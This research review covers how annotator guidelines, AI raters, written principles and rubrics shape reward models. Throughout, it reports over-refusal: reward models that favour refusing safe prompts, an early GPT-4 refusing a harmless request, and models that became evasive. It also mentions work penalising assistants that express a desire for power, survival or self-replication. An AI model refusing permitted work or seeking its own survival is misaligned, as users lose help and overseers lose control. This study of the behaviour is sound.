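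Reward models can turn out very different when annotators pursue different goals. Using Anthropic's 2022 data, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They varied the share of each from 0% to 100% in steps of 10% and kept the total at 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other.

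A reward model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%, so a score far below that means the model learned a preference that is systematically wrong for the other task. For example, a model trained on harmlessness data might learn that the reply that engages less with the request is usually better. It would then pick the less helpful reply to a question about introducing a dog to a cat.

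Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured the effect with newer tests. They trained 54 small reward models, each on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, or both. One of the tests used pairs of responses to XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts. The right choice was the refusal for an unsafe prompt and the answer for a safe one.

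| Training data | Correctly preferred a refusal | Correctly preferred an answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The models trained on harmlessness data preferred a refusal for 98.7% of unsafe prompts, but also for about 94% of safe ones. They had learned to favour refusals much more than to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones. The models trained on helpfulness data preferred an answer almost regardless of the prompt. Each kind therefore did very well on half of the test and very badly on the other half.

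Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise that models trained on both kinds of data often did worse than the better of the two specialised models. On one set of dangerous requests, the models trained on both preferred the refusal only 41.6% of the time, compared with 95.8% for those trained on harmlessness data alone. But a specialised model that always prefers refusals will get a perfect score on a test where refusal is always right. On XSTest, which requires telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, the models trained on both did much better.

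The specialised models also differed on tests unrelated to safety. In one, the worse response looked attractive but did not follow the instructions. Models trained on helpfulness data picked the better response only 23.5% of the time, while those trained on harmlessness data picked it 74.3% of the time. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to fool. Another possibility is that the two kinds of model had opposite biases, and that scoring eager, elaborate replies lower happened to give the right answer on this test. On an ordinary set of helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness models were right only 15.9% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the helpfulness models.

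To find out how the goals conflict inside a reward model, the researchers identified the neurons that were most active on each kind of data. About half were the same for both goals, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the models trained on both kinds of data lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Copying in those neurons' activity from the two specialised models tended to push the results on harmlessness tests in opposite directions, but had almost no effect on helpfulness tests.

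Larger models may handle the conflict better. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest reward model but only 1.5% for their largest, which had 4,000 times as many parameters. The 2026 results come from small models, so the problem may be smaller in a current assistant than they suggest.

Neither study isolates the effect of the instructions, because the prompts differed too. The reward models must have learned something about which replies win, since both replies in a comparison follow the same prompt. But they learned it from ordinary requests in one case and from attempts to provoke bad behaviour in the other. The difference might have been much smaller if both sets of instructions had been used with the same prompts. Safe RLHF's annotators judged the same responses for both qualities,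 but this compares two goals, not a short and a long explanation of one goal.

### Predicting people who share the guidelines

A reward model might also learn the habits of particular annotators instead of the standard in the guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by dividing the annotators of InstructGPT's training data into five groups. They trained a reward model on the labels from four groups and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. Accuracy was 69.6% (±0.9) for the group left out and 72.4% (±0.4) for the groups used in training.

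The 2.8-point gap suggests that most of what the reward models learned applied to other members of the team, but that a little was specific to individuals. With about 40 people on the project, each group would have had roughly eight, so the habits of a few could still affect the training data.

The test can't show how much the guidelines contributed to the annotators' shared preferences, because all five groups had the same screening, onboarding and instructions. They might have agreed on many pairs without any of these, since most people prefer an answer that addresses the question. The later evaluation by unscreened annotators partly supports this, but those annotators judged finished assistants and did not take part in this test.

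A second team with different guidelines would make the result more informative. If a reward model trained on the first team's choices predicted the second team's choices 69% of the time, the guidelines would seem to have made little difference. If its accuracy fell to 60%, the loss would be much larger than the 2.8 points that came from changing only the people.

### OpenAI's account of GPT-4

OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that its models sometimes still behaved badly after RLHF, and that this could happen when "instructions to labelers were underspecified" during reward-model data collection. The models might give advice on committing crimes, but might also refuse innocent requests or hedge too much.

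The report includes examples of both. When asked how to make a bomb, an early version of GPT-4 gave an overview of possible steps. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version replied that it could not help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". A later version refused the first request. It answered the second by saying that it could not endorse smoking, then suggesting options such as discount shops and duty-free stores.

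Vague instructions could cause both mistakes. If the guidelines do not specify whether legal but unhealthy products are acceptable, some annotators will reward the refusal and others the list of shops. The reward model's scores will then depend on whatever pattern it finds, such as the presence of a word like "cigarettes". This is only a possible explanation, because OpenAI did not report an experiment in which giving annotators fuller instructions eliminated the mistakes.

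OpenAI's remedy was to add a second source of reward. It gave a GPT-4 classifier a written rubric and had it sort responses into categories, for example:

- a refusal in the desired style;
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one;
- a response with disallowed content;
- a safe response that does not refuse.

OpenAI then rewarded refusals of harmful requests and penalised refusals of requests known to be safe. The categories distinguish good refusals from evasive ones, which Anthropic's harmlessness labels did not.

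Compared with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content, and it followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests 29% more often. OpenAI credits its safety measures as a whole, which included extra training prompts and data from outside experts as well as the written rubric. GPT-4 was also a more capable model, so the figures don't isolate the rubric's effect.

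### Following guidelines all the way to an assistant

None of these studies tested whether detailed guidelines produce a better assistant than minimal instructions. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign annotators to different guidelines for the same responses, then train a model on each set of labels. A search that included work from 2026 found no such experiment.

Two projects from 2026 partly address how instructions carry over into reward models and assistants. *JudgmentBench* compares people's preferences with scores they gave using a rubric, so it varies the form of the judgement. The *RubricBench* test by Zhang and colleagues varies the checklist but measures only how often people chose correctly.

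The full experiment would need at least three groups of labelers, one given minimal instructions and two given the same detailed guidelines. Comparing the two groups with the same guidelines would show how much reward models differ when only the people change. The researchers would test each reward model on new labels from every group and on a standard independent of the groups, such as checked facts or the choices of the people who wrote the prompts. The independent standard is needed because each reward model might score best on its own group's labels.

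The researchers would then train an assistant with each reward model and have people who had seen neither set of guidelines compare the assistants' responses. This stage matters because small differences in reward can have no effect on the trained assistant or can change which answer it gives. It would also reveal side effects that were not part of the guidelines, such as longer answers or more refusals.

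The labels need not be expensive. Detecting a rise from 80% to 90% in how often annotators choose the accurate answer takes about 200 independent choices in each group, but training a reward model takes far more. If each of the three groups judged 10,000 pairs at three minutes a pair, the work would take 1,500 hours in total and cost $30,000 at $20 an hour. It would be better to spread that work over many annotators than a few, because thousands of choices by the same five people reveal little about how anyone else would apply the guidelines.

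## Giving written guidelines to AI raters

When a developer changes a guideline, human annotators have to learn the new version and may have to judge old responses again. Relabeling 100,000 comparisons at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours. An AI rater, a language model that judges responses in place of a person, can apply the new version to all 100,000 comparisons once someone edits its prompt.

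Anthropic developed Constitutional AI in 2022 partly to save this time. Bai and colleagues also wanted to make the goals of training easier to inspect by writing them as a page of principles that anyone can read, because nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and summarise their combined effect.

Imprecise instructions had also caused problems at OpenAI. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain that annotators given such instructions can fall back on their personal biases. In one experiment, some annotators ranking responses to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

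A gap in the instructions caused a bigger problem. Annotators collected four responses to each prompt and scored them from 1 to 7. The instructions called for a diverse set, but did not specify how often the set for a safe request should include a refusal, which would get a low score. Only a third of the safe requests had one, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The resulting model refused every safe request in the researchers' test, although safety comparisons made up only about 1% of the reward model's data. To fix this, the researchers added a refusal by hand to the responses for every safe request, then trained the model again.

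### From a principle to a label

Constitutional AI replaced human labels for harmlessness but kept them for helpfulness. It produced each harmlessness label in five steps:

1. The assistant wrote two responses to a prompt designed to provoke harm.
2. Software picked one of 16 written principles at random. One asked which response was less harmful, and told the AI rater to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.
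3. Software combined the conversation, the principle and the two responses into a multiple-choice question, and put a few solved examples before it.
4. The AI rater gave a probability to each answer, A or B.
5. Those probabilities became the label for training the reward model.

Anthropic produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

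A human annotator's choice counts as all or nothing, but an AI rater's label can be a probability. If the AI rater gives response A a probability of q, and A's reward is Δ higher than B's, the loss becomes

$$L = -q \ln \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\ln\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

This loss is smallest when σ(Δ) equals q, so a probability of 0.8 has the same effect as 80% of annotators choosing A. If 0.8 were rounded up to 1, training would keep widening the gap. Bai and colleagues found that probabilities worked much better than rounded labels.

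The researchers also had the AI rater write out its reasoning before answering. It then usually gave one response a probability close to 1. The researchers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap between the two responses' scores at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Without the limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

When the assistant became too harsh towards people who made harmful requests, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory responses and overreactions. This seemed to help, though they judged this only by reading samples. With human annotators, the same correction would have required new labels.

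### Splitting a policy into yes/no questions

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the AI rater to decide what counts as harmful. Mu and colleagues thought a real product needed a much more detailed policy. Theirs covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigned each kind of request a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal or full help.

They found that language models were better at answering narrow questions than at scoring a response against a whole policy. They therefore divided the policy into propositions, which are statements that are either true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". Rules then turned combinations of answers into a ranking. In simplified form:

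| Request | Ideal | Less good | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Refuses without judging the user | Refuses but judges the user | Complies |
| Safe | Complies and is helpful | Complies but is not helpful | Does not comply |

To test and adjust the AI rater's prompts, the researchers themselves labeled the propositions for 518 responses. The largest model they tried as an AI rater was right 93.6% of the time, and the smallest 43.8%.

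The answers then went straight into the assistant's training:

$$R_{total} = R_{helpful} + \sum_i w_i \, \phi_i$$

R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. Most of the φ_i are the AI rater's probabilities that particular propositions are true, and software fits the weights w_i so that a better-ranked response scores at least 1 point more in total than a worse one. If the helpfulness model scores bomb instructions 2 points above a polite refusal, the rules must score the refusal at least 3 points higher than the instructions.

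Mu and colleagues compared this method with human safety labels. Their annotators knew the policy, had months of experience with similar work and followed detailed scoring guidelines. Researchers then judged the trained models' responses without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
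| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rules and an AI rater | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with the rules removed more than half of the unsafe responses and barely increased refusals of safe requests. Training on human labels removed all the unsafe responses, but the model then refused about 15% of safe requests. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the model trained on human labels was again the safest under automatic grading, scoring 99.8%, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with the rules and 69.3% for the model trained on helpfulness data alone.

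Mu and colleagues sum up each model with an F1 score, which weights safety and willingness to answer equally. The model trained with rules scored 97.1 and the one trained on human labels scored 91.7, but a model trained on helpfulness data alone scored 95.8. A developer who considers one set of bomb instructions worse than several needless refusals would weight safety more heavily, and might prefer the model trained on human labels.

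The experiment also changed how judgments affected the assistant. Human labels worked through a reward model, which can lose details of the guidelines, while the rules applied directly to each response. The rules could also correct a reward model trained on outdated safety data. When the researchers added them, the assistant became safer and refused about 10% fewer safe requests.

### Short or long guidance

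Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* whether one broad idea could replace a list of specific rules. They wanted reward models to mark down responses in which an assistant expressed a desire for power, survival or self-replication, showed a liking for risk, or insisted on its own identity. They wrote four principles for each of these traits, and nine general principles that were all variations on doing what is best for humanity.

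In the most controlled comparison, an AI rater judged the same pairs of responses under each set of principles. It saw one principle at a time in both cases, so the main difference was how specific the principle was, not how much text the rater had to read.

The general principles worked almost as well as the specific ones for some traits. They were weakest on identity, where the reward model scored the safer answer higher only about 60% of the time, perhaps because a chatbot's claim to an identity has no obvious connection to the good of humanity. The general principles also seemed to work only with the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters, but a model with 52 billion could handle the simpler traits with specific principles.

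The general principles did better on ordinary harmfulness, which the specific principles did not address. General rules therefore covered more of the problems the researchers had not listed, though specific rules gave more control over the listed ones. But an assistant trained only on labels from the general principles eventually became evasive, which did not happen when the researchers added human comparisons for helpfulness.

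Kundu and colleagues saw a "potentially huge problem" in relying on the AI system to interpret general principles. What counts as good for humanity varies between cultures and periods, and a model's interpretation depends on its training data in ways that are hard to trace.

Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024), in *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*, varied the amount of detail more widely. One copy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a doctor and another played a patient. A third copy gave the doctor feedback, and the doctor then repeated the consultation. The third copy followed one of four sets of instructions: about 50 points of good practice in talking to patients, a short guide to empathy, a request for feedback to a doctor, or a request for feedback with no mention of doctors.

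The researchers then had 215 people compare the resulting conversations. The detailed guidance did best at building a relationship, involving the patient in decisions and responding to emotions. It made no clear difference to how well the doctor gathered or explained information. It did worse than both requests for feedback without guidelines at making sure patients understood how to look after their health. People showed no clear overall preference, and many disliked wordy or overly emotional replies even when they rated them more empathetic.

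The detailed guidance had an advantage because the questions people answered came from the same framework. It may also have had a disadvantage because feedback was limited to 100 words, too few to cover 50 points. Redgate and colleagues used only two medical cases, with one conversation per case for each set of instructions, and did not train a model. The results suggest that extra detail can improve some medical skills more than others, but they are weaker evidence about which skills it improves.

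### A rubric for each prompt

General guidelines can't list everything that a good answer to a particular question should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate checklist for each prompt, usually with 7 to 20 items. In one version of their method, an AI rater marks each item as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

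where c_j is the mark for item j and w_j its weight. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall counts for 0.9.

Consider the two answers to the runner who wanted an eight-week plan. Response A had a full schedule and an invented study, while B had sound advice but no schedule. Suppose A's schedule includes rest days and an expert has written this rubric:

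| Item | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a schedule for all eight weeks | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Cites no invented evidence | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Allows rest between runs | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends suitable shoes | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.59** | **0.66** |

B wins, but without the optional item about shoes, A would win by 0.65 to 0.62. A minor item can therefore settle a conflict between honesty and usefulness that the expert never considered.

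In the other version, the AI rater reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues used this version to train a small model on about 3,500 medical prompts, then tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench:

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Overall score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rubrics written by a model | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
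| Rubrics written by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics made a large difference, though the test favoured them because HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics. Rubrics written by people were only slightly better than rubrics a model wrote on its own, and no better than those it wrote with a reference answer. An expert might contribute as much by supplying a good answer as by writing a rubric. In separate tests, using the same list of items, such as "response is concise", for every prompt worked less well than using rubrics written for each prompt.

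The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a later project that used expert-written rubrics to teach larger models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, to follow complex instructions. Another project found that combining rubrics with automatic checks for correct answers worked better than either alone.

### Learning rubrics from experts' choices

Writing a rubric for every prompt takes a lot of expert time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead collected comparisons and trained a model to write rubrics that agreed with those comparisons.

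Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compared pairs of long research reports. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. Under their guidelines, they were to make an overall choice based on whether the reports answered the question and on their usefulness, completeness and coherence, in that order of priority if these conflicted. They were also told not to reward length, formatting or the number of citations.

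Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, or roughly 2,800 to 4,200 hours in total.

The rubric generator then wrote rubrics for the same queries. An AI rater used each rubric to score both reports, and the generator earned a reward if the experts' choice scored higher. A language model's opinion of the rubric's quality also counted, but added less than one percentage point to the final accuracy. On pairs the generator had not trained on, rubrics identified the experts' choice at these rates:

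| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.78% |
| Written for each query by OpenAI's GPT-5 | 60.80% |
| Written for each query by the trained generator | 65.68% |

The general rubric did no better than guessing. The test had about 565 pairs, so each figure is uncertain by about 2 points. The researchers then used rubrics to train a report-writing system. On a public test, the system scored 49.3 when trained with the trained generator's rubrics and 43.4 when trained with GPT-5's rubrics, although an AI rater also graded that test.

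Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit on the generator's accuracy. But the agreement rate alone does not determine that limit, as with InstructGPT's 72.6%. If every pair split experts about 83 to 17, a perfect predictor would match the majority of three experts about 92% of the time. The generator could therefore have much more room to improve than they suggest.

### What people still do

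AI raters reduce the number of labels that people have to produce, but people still have to decide what the labels should reward. This can take little expert work, as a project at the investment company Vanguard shows. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn users' questions into better search queries. Experts reviewed about 100 rewritten queries, graded whether the retrieved documents answered the user's question, and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria and checked an AI rater's scores against the experts' grades before using the scores in training.

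The rubric, combined with an automatic measure of the search results, improved retrieval by up to about 6% over a simple pass/fail reward. That gain doesn't show how much the experts' knowledge contributed. The training method compares eight attempts at each question, and the model learns nothing from a question if all eight get the same reward. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, all eight will fail 43% of the time, so almost any finer scale would help. The researchers also ran the test on general-knowledge questions, where financial expertise matters less.

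People also have to settle cases that the written guidelines don't cover. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who learn what a rule means partly from how earlier judges applied it. When earlier cases support more than one reading, a judge has to choose between them by appealing to values such as justice.

Mu and colleagues' policy allows stories in which a character dies by suicide but forbids instructions for self-harm. A request for a story that describes a method in usable detail falls under both rules. An AI rater will label the request anyway, and may give it the same label every time, but the developer still has to decide whether that label is right. The developer can then add the case to the rater's prompt as an example.

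### Applying a bad rule consistently

An AI rater can apply a flawed guideline more consistently than people would. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to prefer any response with the US hotline number, wherever the user lives. If 30% of human annotators ignore the rule because they see it makes no sense, the reward gap in favour of the number is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. An AI rater that follows the rule 98% of the time produces a gap of 3.89. A developer who looks into the disagreement among the human annotators will also find the bad rule, but the AI rater's labels show little disagreement to investigate.

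Drawing principles at random limits the damage any one of them can do. If one of Constitutional AI's 16 principles had been badly worded, it would have affected about 11,400 of the 182,831 labels. But random selection doesn't help if all the principles share a mistake, or if the AI rater misreads them all in the same way. Mu and colleagues warn that replacing human feedback with a model's could magnify the model's biases, and suggest using human data alongside the model's feedback.

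Whether a developer notices a bad rule depends on what the reference labels measure. Mu and colleagues recorded whether each proposition was true of each of their 518 responses. A developer can use those labels to find out that an AI rater has misapplied a rule, but not that the rule itself is wrong. Vanguard's experts graded whether the search had found an answer, which does not depend on the rubric, so their grades could have exposed any criterion that rewarded useless queries.
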